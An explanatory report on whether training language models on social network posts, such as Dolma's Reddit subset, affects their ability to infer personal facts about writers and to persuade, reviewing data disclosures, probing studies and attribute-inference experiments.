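# What training on social network data does to language models' ability to persuade and to infer personal facts

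## What is social network data, and how much of it do language models train on?

Social network data is the text of posts, comments and messages on platforms such as Reddit, X and Facebook. It may come with metadata that the platform records about the text, such as its author, its thread and how many votes or likes it received. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, have trained them on this data for years, along with web pages, books, scientific papers and code.

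Training on social network data matters because language models can often guess private facts about people from a few paragraphs of their writing, and can change people's minds in conversation. Social networks are full of people talking about themselves and arguing with each other, so their posts may have taught the models both skills, and the models may be worse at both without them. Testing this requires changing the training data and measuring the effect, because a study that only finds a model good at guessing ages doesn't show where the ability came from. The cleanest test is an ablation, which means training the same model twice, once with a data source and once without it, and keeping everything else the same.

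### How a language model learns

A language model works with tokens, which are short pieces of text such as common words or fragments of rarer ones. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Developers also measure amounts of text in tokens.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs the model over a huge body of text and, at each position, adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to give a higher probability to the token that came next. Nobody labels the text or marks the important parts. The model learns about grammar, chemistry or people's home lives because this helps it predict the next token.

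Continual pretraining means further pretraining a finished model on new text. A hospital might take a model someone else released and train it on a few million pages of medical writing, for a small fraction of what the original training cost.

Post-training is all the training after pretraining that shapes how a model responds. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and the training procedure rewards the better ones. A pretrained model only continues the text it is given, and post-training turns it into an assistant that answers questions and declines to answer some.

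### Guessing facts and changing minds

Suppose a woman complains on Reddit, under a pseudonym, that the trams had stopped by the time her shift on the ward ended. A reader can guess that she works in a hospital, in a city with trams. Guessing a fact about a person that their text does not state is called attribute inference. Profiling combines many such guesses with the facts a person does state. If she also posts about her daughter's exams and about the rent, the reader might describe her as a hospital worker, probably in her forties, with a teenage child and not much money to spare. Re-identification means finding the real person behind the pseudonym, or another account of the same person. For example, the reader might find a nurse on Facebook who told the same story about the tram under her own name.

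This differs from memorisation, in which a model reproduces a fact or passage from its training text. For example, a model might recite the woman's phone number because it appeared in that text. Guessing her job from a post the model has never seen requires inference, so deleting phone numbers from the training text prevents the model from reciting them but does not affect its ability to guess her job.

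Persuasion is communication that changes a person's attitude, belief or action. Suppose the same woman, who had no plans to get a flu vaccine, books one after talking to a chatbot for ten minutes. She might have booked it anyway, so researchers measure the effect as the difference between people who had the conversation and a control group who did not. Personalisation means fitting the message to facts about its recipient. For example, the chatbot might mention the frail patients on the woman's ward. It can do this only if she has told it about the ward or it has inferred that she works on one, so personalised persuasion can depend on the ability to infer personal facts.

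### Four routes from a post to a model

Posts reach a language model by four routes, and only three of them are training.

A developer can use social network data as a separate pretraining source by collecting posts in bulk, then choosing how to clean them and how large a share of the training data they make up. Posts can also come in through a general web crawl. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in much pretraining, holds whatever its crawler could fetch, which can include forum threads and news articles that quote tweets. A model may therefore have trained on Reddit threads even if its list of sources doesn't include Reddit.

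Developers can also use posts as post-training examples. A developer might take questions from a cooking forum, pair each with the answer that got the most votes, and train the model to reply like those answers. The developer is then using an engagement signal (a count of likes, votes, replies or shares) as a measure of quality.

The remaining route is text that the model reads during use, such as a stranger's comment history that a user pastes in or a thread that a chatbot opens while searching the web. This is not training, because the model's weights do not change, but it may be all someone needs to infer personal facts about the stranger. Even if a developer removes every post from the training data, users can still give the model a stranger's posts.

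### A worked case: the Reddit posts in Dolma

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, released Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens of English, together with the tools used to make it. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) document in *Dolma* how they processed each source, including Reddit.

The team took the posts from Pushshift, an archive of Reddit data. The subset contains 378 million posts from December 2005 to March 2023, or 80 billion tokens. A table in the same paper lists 89 billion out of 3,059 billion, counted with the tokenizer of Meta's Llama models (a tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different tokenizers produce different counts). By either count, Reddit makes up less than 3% of the corpus. The table also lists 377 million Reddit documents with an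 average size of about 900 bytes, so the 378 million are almost certainly the posts left after filtering.

On Reddit, a submission opens a thread, and a comment replies to a submission or to another comment. The team's filters removed comments shorter than 500 characters, submissions shorter than 400, and anything over 40,000. The minimum was lower for submissions because they looked better on inspection. A 500-character comment is eighty or ninety words long, so the filters removed quick jokes, one-line disagreements and a good deal of ordinary back-and-forth.

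Comments also needed a score of at least three, counting votes in favour minus votes against. Soldaini and colleagues set this threshold because low-scoring comments tend to be deep inside a thread or to provoke emotionally charged exchanges. The filter makes sense for a corpus of clean prose, but it is an odd choice for anyone interested in persuasion, because people who disagree keep replying to each other deep in a thread. The remaining comments lean towards those an audience liked. The pipeline uses votes only to select documents and doesn't include them in the text, so the model can't learn from the scores which of two arguments readers preferred.

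The team discarded posts that their authors had deleted or marked as "over 18", and posts that moderators had removed. It then excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums. Reddit had banned some of these, and others were adult forums, including any subreddit with more than a tenth of its posts tagged as unsafe for work. The team ran classifiers for hateful and sexual content on the rest. Finally, it removed exact duplicates, which on Reddit include "copypasta", blocks of text that users repeat from thread to thread as a joke.

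The team also filtered for personal information, but only for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (the numbers that identify a device on the internet). On web pages with only a few of these, it replaced each with a placeholder. Reddit posts are short, so it deleted any post that contained one. The filter finds these items by their patterns, such as a string of digits or characters around an "@" sign. A post in which a man gives his age, his trade and the name of his village doesn't match these patterns, so it stays in the data. The filter therefore gives some protection against a model memorising contact details, but it removes almost none of the text from which a model could learn how ages, trades and villages show up in writing.

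The team's most consequential choice was how to format Reddit threads. A thread is a tree, with replies branching off replies, but a language model reads text as a single sequence, so the tree has to be flattened. The team tried three formats: making every submission and comment a separate document, joining a thread's comments into a dialogue but keeping the submission separate, and putting the submission and all its comments into one document. For each format, it trained a model with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable weights; a large model has hundreds of billions), stopping each run at 150 billion tokens. Separate documents gave the best results on the team's benchmarks, and Dolma stores Reddit that way. Soldaini and colleagues guess that the artificial formatting needed to join a thread together hurt the other two formats, but they don't explore this further.

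A comment that opens with "No, and here is why" therefore reaches the model without the claim it disputes or the reply that would show whether it convinced anyone. The data also loses author linkage, meaning any information about which posts come from the same person. If the nurse's tram story and her post about the rent appear in unrelated places among 377 million documents, the model has no indication that one woman wrote both. The format with whole threads would have restored only part of this information, since it groups posts by conversation and not by writer. The benchmarks used to choose the format test things like science questions and common sense, so we can't tell from the experiment whether whole threads would have made a model better at inferring facts about people or at arguing with them.

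Dolma also contains 2.28 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, more than 28 times the Reddit subset. If 1% of that text came from forum threads or social media posts, it would add about 23 billion tokens of social network data to the 80 billion from Reddit. *Dolma* does not report this amount, so the figure of under 3% covers only the labelled Reddit subset, and the total share of social network data could be higher.

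### What other developers have reported

Google once used a much larger share than three per cent. An appendix to *LaMDA* (2022) reports that dialogue from public forums made up 50% of the pretraining data for LaMDA, a model Google built for conversation. The rest came from web pages, Wikipedia and programming sites. The dataset held 1.12 billion dialogues containing 13.39 billion utterances, about twelve each. Google chose this mix to make the model robust in dialogue.

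PaLM, a general-purpose model with 540 billion parameters, was trained on a similar mix. *Searching for Needles in a Haystack* (Briakou, Cherry and Foster, 2023), a study of how PaLM came to translate, reports that its 780 billion training tokens were 50% social media conversations, 27% web pages, 13% books, and small portions of code, Wikipedia and news. The conversations therefore made up 390 billion tokens, nearly five times Dolma's Reddit subset. Unlike in that subset, a document could be a whole conversation, which the developers cut into stretches of at most 2,048 tokens, so PaLM was trained on text in which people answered one another. Neither this breakdown nor the previous model's names the platforms. Both models are now several generations old, and their proportions are no guide to what Google does today.

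*Chasing Shadows* (2025), a paper on pitfalls in security research with language models, tabulates what developers have disclosed about their training data. It lists WebText, about eight million web pages linked from Reddit, as the training data for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019). Votes on Reddit helped select these pages, but the text came from the pages themselves, not from Reddit users' posts. GPT-3 used a successor to WebText along with Common Crawl, books and Wikipedia. The table gives less detail for later models. For GPT-4 it has only the phrase "licensed, created, and publicly-available data sources", and for Meta's Llama 2 it gives a total of two trillion tokens with no breakdown by source.

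The Allen Institute included Reddit in the training data for its first OLMo model but left it out of two later ones. Groeneveld and colleagues (2024), in *OLMo*, trained the first model on Dolma and list Reddit at 80 billion tokens. For a later model, the institute switched to a different web corpus and tested whether adding Reddit helped. The developers found no consistent gains, had no strong intuition about why, and left Reddit out of the final mix (*OLMoE*, 2024). *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) doesn't list Reddit among its pretraining sources either.

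*Olmo 3* (2025) uses a pretraining mix of 5.93 trillion tokens from six sources. Reddit is not one of them, and 76% of the mix is web pages from Common Crawl. Reddit data is used in midtraining, a short late phase of next-token training on 100 billion tokens of selected text, 5.9% of which is a dataset called "Reddit to Flashcards". To make it, the developers chose academically relevant subreddits and had GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rewrite pairs of submissions and comments as multiple-choice questions. In a trial run, training on a mix that was half flashcards gave a score three points higher on MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, than training on web text alone. The flashcards keep information from the posts, but hardly anything about the people who wrote them can remain. They make up about 0.1% of the tokens across both stages.

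Reddit also influenced the rest of the corpus. The developers scored web pages with a quality classifier whose examples of good text included ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. They removed low-scoring documents and included the best ones up to seven times. *Olmo 3* describes web filters that target spam, adult content, repetition and similar problems rather than social networks, so Reddit threads that Common Crawl had captured could remain. Even the most open developer in the field can therefore claim only that its corpus has no dedicated Reddit source, not that it contains no Reddit text.

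### Licences, and platforms that train on their own users

Dolma's Reddit posts came from an archive, but since 2024 the large developers have been able to buy access from Reddit itself. Quartz (2026) reports that Reddit has sold access to its posts to Google and OpenAI, and that OpenAI's licence lets it train its models on them. The terms are not public, but according to mythos.one's *Reddit's Data Licensing Deals*, a digest of the company's filings, Reddit told investors in February 2024 that it had signed licences lasting two to three years and worth $203 million in total. It did not name the buyers. Reddit earned $140 million in 2025 and $130 million in the first nine months of 2026 from the revenue category that includes licensing.

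Licence payments are weak evidence of how much models train on this data, however, because a licence can cover posts that a chatbot looks up while answering a question as well as posts in a pretraining corpus. Reddit's pricing ideas suggest an emphasis on lookups. Its executives have floated a scheme under which the company would earn more as its posts became more vital to AI answers, as Klaudia Jaźwińska describes in the *Columbia Journalism Review*.

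Reddit's licensing deals may also be running out. At the end of September 2026, Reddit had $62.4 million of contracted work still to deliver, mostly under long-term licences, with about half due in 2027. In August, The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that the shares had fallen 21%, their worst rout ever, after Reddit announced no new licences. Reddit also plans to end access to its old, free public data interface in March 2027 while keeping its existing agreements, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping, Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Archives of the kind used to build Dolma depend on open access, so outside researchers may find it harder than licensees to build the next such corpus.

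Meta and X own their platforms, so they need no licence to train on the posts there. In Europe, data protection law is the main constraint on them. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train on the public posts and comments of adults in the European Union, and offered users a form to object. A German consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop this. On 23 May 2025 the court refused, finding after a summary examination that Meta could rely on its "legitimate interests", a legal ground for using personal data without consent.

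X had met more resistance. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead European supervisor of both companies, went to the Irish High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. X agreed to stop using posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and in April 2025 the Commission opened an inquiry into the practice. These proceedings establish that both companies have trained on posts or set out to do so, but not how many posts, in what format, or with which metadata. A platform that owns the data could keep the author and the thread attached to every post.

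### What the disclosure rules bring out

Two laws now require developers to describe their training data. The European Union's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). According to *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, a guide by the law firm WilmerHale, providers must list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped and report whether they used data from users of their services, including social media.

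Late in 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found nothing close to the required detail for GPT-5, Gemini 3 or Mistral's new models. More summaries had been published by the summer of 2026. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the Dublin research lab AIAL, found that one of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models had a summary and another did not. None of the summaries mentioned the data sources over which developers were being sued. AIAL's scoreboard, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives each summary two grades. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Grok 4.5 has a C for both.

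Even a complete summary would not show what share of the training data comes from social networks. Kieran Maynard's *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency* collects the filings in one dataset, and the fields are coarse: a size band for each type of data, a cut-off date, and a yes or no for each category of source. Maynard notes that the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", includes Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and a model with only three billion parameters.

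Kieran Maynard reports that the answer on user data is yes for OpenAI and Meta, and no for the open European models Apertus and Bielik. OpenAI says it means data from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. For Meta, whose services include Facebook and Instagram, a yes could mean that user data makes up anywhere from a tiny part of the corpus to a large one. A band and a yes are not enough to work out what fraction of a current commercial model's training text came from social networks.

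California's law requires even less precision. Assembly Bill 2013 required developers to publish documentation of their training data by 1 January 2026, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, an entry in a database of AI laws. PYMNTS points out that the law requires only a "high-level summary" and does not define how detailed it must be. OpenAI and Anthropic complied, but xAI sued, arguing that the law exposes trade secrets and is too vague to follow because it does not define even "datasets". According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)*, lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI replied that the trade secret argument looks weaker now that two competitors have complied.

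## Why would predicting people's posts teach a model about the people?

In pretraining, a model only has to predict the next token. Different people write different things, so a good guess about who is writing improves the prediction. A model trained on posts by millions of people can therefore predict better by learning how different kinds of people write.

### Guessing the writer to guess the word

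Let *a* stand for a kind of author, such as a nurse or a teacher. The probability of the next token, given the text so far, is then:

p(next | text) = sum over a of p(next | a, text) × p(a | text)

The first factor is the probability of the token if an author of kind *a* is writing. The second is the probability, given the text so far, that such an author is writing. The equation follows from the rules of probability, so it holds for any way of dividing authors into kinds. A model that misjudges the author will predict worse wherever different authors would continue the text differently.

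Suppose half the members of a forum are nurses and half are teachers. A post mentions a late shift, sore feet and a missed tram, each of which is four times as likely to appear in a nurse's post as in a teacher's. If the cues are independent, each multiplies the odds that the writer is a nurse by four, raising them from even to 64 to 1, a probability of about 98.5%. Now suppose the next word is "ward" with probability 0.02 if the writer is a nurse and 0.002 if the writer is a teacher. A model that used the cues would give "ward" a probability of about 0.0197, compared with 0.011, the average of the two, for a model that ignored them.

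Training scores each prediction by its loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and cutting it by one nat means giving the right token about 2.72 times as much probability. When the next word is "ward", the loss is 4.51 nats for the model that ignored the cues and 3.93 for the model that used them, a difference of 0.58.

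Usually the next word is something else, and the second model does very slightly worse because it moved some probability to "ward". Averaged over both outcomes, using the cues reduces the loss in predicting whether "ward" comes next by only about 0.003 nats. That is tiny, but pretraining covers trillions of tokens, and many words depend a little on who is writing them.

The example overstates how much the odds would grow, because real cues overlap. People who work late tend to miss trams whatever their job, so the cues together would raise the odds by a factor of less than 4 × 4 × 4. The argument also applies only to facts that affect what people write. Blood type hardly affects writing, so next-token prediction does almost nothing to train a model to infer it.

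To predict posts, a model could learn that late shifts, sore feet and the word "ward" go together without connecting them to the word "nurse". For it to answer a question about the writer's job, its training data must also include text that makes this connection, such as posts that begin "As a nurse, I...", which are common on social networks.

### From the equation to a trained model

The equation describes good prediction, and a real model might fall well short of it. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, tested the idea on a small scale with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and the rest believed both sets, even where they contradicted each other. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them without author labels. Halfway through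 an article, a simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for the first type made the network write that type's propositions 89% of the time.

Andreas cautions that real models infer an author's beliefs and goals only partially. They sometimes contradict themselves within a paragraph, which a model that represented its author well would not do.

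Similar evidence exists for transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on strings of symbols produced by processes with a few hidden states. They calculated what an ideal observer would believe about the hidden state after each string, and could recover those beliefs from the transformer's activations (the numbers it computes as it reads). In one process, different beliefs often led to the same forecast for the next symbol, yet the activations still differed. A language model might likewise retain information about a writer's job through sentences where the job makes no difference to the next word, though a person is far more complicated than these processes.

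*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) shows that when training text comes from several distinct sources, a model that predicts well has to infer from the context which source it is reading. The paper counts models' ability to "home in on their users" as a case of this. It also shows that a model's performance on one pattern depends on all the patterns in its training data. Removing a large group of authors from the training data should therefore change how a model interprets text by the remaining authors or by a stranger. The result applies to text that resembles the training data, and it doesn't estimate how much a real model would lose if a developer removed Reddit.

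### Linking one person's posts

So far the model has had to infer the author from a single document. If the training data includes author linkage, it can use the person's other posts too. Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, make this the training task. Instead of predicting each word from the earlier words of the same post, their model estimates:

Pr(w(t, i) | w(t, 1…i−1), U(1…t−1))

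Here w(t, i) is word *i* of a person's *t*-th post, and U is a "human state" that the model builds from that person's earlier posts. U could range from a record of every word the person has written before to a state that is the same for everyone, which would make the task ordinary language modelling.

Soni and colleagues built U as a vector, a list of numbers, inside a modified GPT-2. The model reads a person's posts in date order, in blocks of 1,024 tokens, and after each block it updates the vector, which influences how it reads the next block. The training data came from about 100,000 Facebook and Twitter users, each with at least 50 posts and 1,000 words. The researchers gave the model no ages, jobs or other personal attributes. Its word predictions improved as it read more of a person's posts, though some of the gain may come from reading longer stretches of text.

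Ordinary training treats texts by one person as if they were independent, which the same group calls an ecological fallacy. A model trained this way can still infer the author afresh within each document, as the one in Andreas's experiment did, but it loses the connection between documents. *Large Human Language Models* (Soni, Schwartz and colleagues, 2023) therefore overstates the problem in suggesting that a model with no notion of authors can be seen as treating everyone's documents as the work of "a single universal author".

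Suppose the nurse's three cues in the forum example are in three different posts. A model that sees one post at a time reaches odds of at most 4 to 1, or 80%, that the author is a nurse, and gives "ward" a probability of 0.0164. A model that sees all three posts reaches 98.5% and gives "ward" a probability of 0.0197, which reduces its loss by a further 0.18 nats when the word occurs. Linking a person's posts therefore rewards the model for carrying facts about that person from one post to the next, which is most of what profiling requires. If each *a* in the equation is an individual instead of a group, the same calculation amounts to re-identification.

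Dolma's separate, unsigned Reddit documents offer no such reward, but a platform's own data could.

### Learning what changes a mind

The same argument applies to persuasion if the training text shows how people responded to attempts to persuade them. The best-known example is r/ChangeMyView, a subreddit where people explain an opinion in at least 500 characters and invite others to argue them out of it. If an argument works, the poster replies with a delta (the character Δ) and explains how it changed their mind. For *Winning Arguments* (2016), Tan, Niculae and colleagues collected more than 20,000 of these discussions, containing about 1.26 million posts and replies. Several people often try to change the poster's mind in the same discussion, so the data shows which of two similar arguments worked.

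To predict the poster's answer, a model has to estimate whether this argument will succeed with this person. The text helps only somewhat. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers to pick the winner from pairs of similar arguments. A classifier using features that compare an argument's wording with the original post's was right 65.1% of the time, compared with 59.6% for one that used only the argument's words and 50% for guessing. Timing was also associated with success. In discussions with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The researchers make no causal claims about these patterns.

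A delta is also a crude measure of persuasion. *Change My View?* (2026) points out that a delta is all or nothing and comes from one person, so it almost certainly misses smaller shifts of opinion. Votes and likes are even cruder measures because they mostly come from onlookers, many of whom may have agreed already.

Text-only corpora often lose even this information. Dolma leaves out the votes and splits up threads, which separates any delta that passed its length filter from the argument that earned it.

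Even if the training data includes whole threads and every delta, the case that it improves persuasion is weaker than the case that it improves personal inference. Inferring facts about a writer directly helps a model predict the writer's next word. Training on debates teaches a model to argue as their participants did, and most attempts to change someone's view on r/ChangeMyView fail. A model might learn which arguments work and still produce a typical, unsuccessful one unless a prompt or post-training steers it towards the better ones.

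### Could other text teach the same things?

The main objection is that the equation applies to any text with more than one author. Novels contain dialogue from characters who are identified as nurses. A local newspaper gives a man's age, trade and village just before quoting him. Blogs and interviews link people's language to their lives at much greater length than a tweet does. If these sources teach the same connections, a model trained without any social network posts might be nearly as good at inferring personal facts.

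Product reviews provide a small piece of evidence that predicting text can teach a model about the writer. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, and predicted favourable or unfavourable ratings with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote. The network learned to infer something about the writer without labels or social network data, though an opinion of a product is very different from a personal fact such as a home town.

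Text grouped by author is also available outside social networks. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) assembled 889 million tokens of such text for a larger version of human language modelling. Reddit and Twitter supplied 27% of it, and the rest came from books, blogs, Amazon reviews and the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Books were the largest source by tokens but had only 3,425 authors, compared with more than 48,000 for Reddit and Twitter together. Amazon alone had about 31,000, so social networks are not the only source with a large and varied population of writers.

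Inference from several cues can also work when a model has learned some of them poorly or not at all. If the model never learned one of the three cues in the forum example, the odds would be 16 to 1 instead of 64 to 1, and it would still put the probability that the poster is a nurse at 94%. If it learned all three less sharply, so that each tripled the odds instead of quadrupling them, the probability would be 96%. Gaps in learning would hurt accuracy most on short texts with a single cue.

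One reply to this objection is that the other sources differ from social network posts. One novelist writes all the characters, so a fictional nurse talks the way the novelist thinks nurses talk. Journalists choose and trim their quotations. Social networks hold the unedited writing of huge numbers of ordinary people, including things few of them would write anywhere else, such as local slang or complaints about a particular bus route. On this view, removing the posts from the training data would do little harm to a model's ability to recognize a nurse, but more to its ability to place someone in the right part of a city. We can't tell from the theory how large either loss would be.

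### Looking for the user inside chat models

If models do infer who is writing, researchers should be able to find evidence of this in the models' activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact, such as the user's age, from those activations.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes to identify a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, an open chat model from Meta. The training conversations came from language models playing users with these attributes. The best probes were right 94% to 98% of the time. The researchers then shifted the activations towards particular groups and asked questions whose answers might depend on the user. GPT-4 could match the answers to the intended groups in at least 93% of cases.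 When the researchers shifted the activations towards low socioeconomic status, the chatbot claimed that there were no direct flights to Hawaii, although it had offered some before.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, concludes that the probe scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. Garg trained a classifier on the text of the same conversations, using only counts of short runs of characters and words, and it scored 92% to 98%. The invented users' wording revealed so much about them that a probe could succeed just by picking up traces of that wording. The Hawaii experiment is better evidence because the activations changed what the model did, but the direction it found may represent "cheap travel" rather than a belief about the person asking.

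Real conversations are a harder test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models of seven or eight billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 3) multiple-choice questions about the user in a conversation. They then learned to compress each model's activations into 128 numbers. Inserting these numbers into a second copy of the model made it give the same answers without having seen the conversation. Editing the numbers changed Llama's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 21% for a standard steering method and 13% for random changes. The edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time, so the model doesn't store each fact separately.

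Holmov and colleagues also trained probes on prompts that opened with an explicit cue about the user, following *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025). On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored at least 0.98 on other prompts of this kind and about 0.4 on real conversations. Probes trained on the 128 numbers scored 0.66 to 0.68 on the real conversations. All these scores measure how well a probe recovers what the model infers about the user, whether or not the inference is correct.

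An apparent representation of a person may instead be a representation of a topic. Someone who asks about pensions is probably an adult, and a probe could infer that from activations that encode only "pensions". *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) raises this possibility and finds that probes on real conversations beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. Probes can also pick up quirks of their training data. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), a probe for indirect signs that a patient was White pointed to Russia and Eastern Europe, because Russian was the most common language among White patients in the dataset.

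Still, inferences of some kind affect models' answers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared the effects on answers of the race researchers signalled in a prompt and the race the model inferred from it. Where either had a significant effect, the inferred race had the larger one.

We can't tell from these studies which data taught the models to do this, because none of them changed the pretraining data. The most suggestive case is OLMo 3, whose pretraining mix has no dedicated Reddit source. Its user representation still scored 0.66 on real conversations, almost the same as Llama's 0.67 and Qwen's 0.68. This result fits the objection about other text, but it could also be explained by enough forum threads coming in through Common Crawl.

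Post-training is another possible source. *Language Models Model Us*, an essay on how much models can infer about writers, distinguishes the author of a text from the user of a chatbot, and suggests that post-training teaches a model to give the user a special role. The theoretical argument is about authors, but the probing studies examine users, in models that have already been post-trained. A more direct test would probe two models that have had no post-training, one pretrained with social network data and one without.

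## How well do language models infer who someone is from what they write?

Researchers can directly measure what a language model can infer about people by showing it their writing, asking about them and checking its answers. Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, ran the first broad test of this kind, on real Reddit users. They illustrate the task with a made-up comment, modelled on the real ones, whose writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 placed the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual turn, even though the comment names no city.

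### A test on 520 Reddit users

The team sampled 520 users and 5,814 of their comments, written between 2012 and early 2016 in 381 subreddits where people seemed likely to reveal things about themselves. The researchers wanted to know each user's age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, location and place of birth.

The researchers spent about 112 hours reading every profile and recording what they could work out, how certain they were and how hard it had been. They did not ask the users for the right answers. They could see which subreddit each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hardest cases, while the models got only the text of the comments.

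Nine models then made three ranked guesses at each attribute. Staab and colleagues scored the guesses against the 1,066 labels they were at least "quite certain" of. GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Larger models did better. Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

GPT-4's accuracy also varied a lot by attribute. It was 97.8% for sex, 92.7% for place of birth, 91.5% for relationship status, 86.2% for location, 78.3% for age (counting a guess within five years as correct), 71.6% for occupation, 67.8% for education and 62.5% for income, which had only 40 labels.

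These figures measure agreement with the researchers' labels, which could be wrong. Two of the researchers independently labelled about a quarter of the dataset, and where both were fairly certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels. Most disagreements were small, such as "Boston" against "Massachusetts". GPT-4's first guess matched 92.7% of the 222 agreed labels, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been mistakes in the labels.

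A bigger limitation is that the test covers only the facts the researchers could label confidently, about a quarter of the 4,160 (eight attributes for each of 520 people). The 85.5% therefore applies to facts that a careful human reader could work out. GPT-4 would probably do much worse on a random fact about a random Reddit user, because most people's comments contain no clue to, say, their income.

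Some of the labels required almost no inference. The researchers gave 311 of their original 1,184 labels the lowest difficulty rating, and their example for this level is a student who mentions having "a Masters degree in my pocket". To see how GPT-4 did without such statements, they ran the comments through a commercial tool that blanks out places, names, organisations, dates, ages and other numbers, and retested it on the five attributes the tool was meant to cover. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% on the easiest labels, but only from 77.9% to 64.2% on those of medium difficulty. Even after the tool had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 used clues such as regional slang to get the location right about 55% of the time.

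On the hardest labels the drop was smaller still, from 69.2% to 61.5%, but there were only thirteen of these labels, so the difference is one answer.

GPT-4 was scored against the researchers' labels, so it could not outscore them. It did get many of the 51 labels that they had been able to infer only from a subreddit's name, such as r/Houston, which GPT-4 never saw. But its main advantages were cost and speed. Staab and colleagues estimate that using GPT-4 was 100 times cheaper and 240 times faster than human labelling. GPT-4 took 5 to 20 seconds per profile, compared with an average of about 13 minutes for the researchers, and one person can run many copies of it at once. A stalker could already profile one person by reading their old comments, but GPT-4 makes it practical to profile everyone on a forum.

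### What would guessing the commonest answer score?

The essay *Language Models Model Us* compares GPT-3.5's accuracy at inferring personal attributes with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Staab and colleagues' main test lacks this comparison, which matters because an accuracy of 90% means little if nine people in ten share the same answer. The researchers gave the model about 300 words by each of several hundred people, taken from essays on the dating site OkCupid in 2012, and asked it to choose from a short list of answers. The site's users had stated their own attributes, so the researchers didn't have to guess the correct answers.

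| Attribute | Always giving the commonest answer | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Education (college or not) | 55.6% | 79% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| Age (30 and under, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexuality | 93% | 67% |

The model was far better than the baseline at inferring gender, education and ethnicity, somewhat better on age, and much worse on sexuality. About 7 in every 100 people were gay or bisexual, but the model got the sexuality of 33 wrong. At least 26 of those 33 must have been straight people it labeled gay or bisexual, so at most about one in five of the people it labeled that way were gay or bisexual.

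Answering "straight" every time is 93% accurate but reveals nothing about anyone. GPT-3.5 did pick up real clues to people's sexuality, but it drew much too strong a conclusion from them. The researchers also scored the probabilities it gave to each answer, using the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities and the truth and so penalises confident mistakes heavily. On age and sexuality, the model initially scored worse than a baseline that gave each answer its share of the population. After the researchers rescaled its probabilities to correct for overconfidence, it beat that baseline on all five attributes.

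A baseline that always gives the most common answer would rarely be right about location, where the model could name any place in the world, so 86% on the Reddit data is impressive. The same baseline might score well on sex or relationship status, which have only a few possible answers. If most of the labelled users were men, for example, a model could get part of the 97.8% for sex by always answering "male".

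Staab and colleagues also ran a test that avoids both this problem and the problem of uncertain labels. They used tweets from a 2018 competition whose organisers knew each author's gender and had included equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would score 50%. GPT-4 read 100 tweets by each of 1,900 people and correctly identified the gender of 1,715, or 90%. The best competition entry, a system trained for the task on 3,000 labelled authors, had scored 82%. The comparison is rough, because the competition's test set was not available and the team had to draw its 1,900 people from the training set. Still, a general-purpose model with no special training probably matched or beat the specialised systems of five years earlier.

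*Language Models Model Us* tested demographic attributes because existing datasets pair them with people's writing. The paper argues that inferences about personality, beliefs and how readily someone trusts others matter more, particularly for manipulation, but are harder to measure. High accuracy on gender is not evidence that a model can infer any of these other traits accurately.

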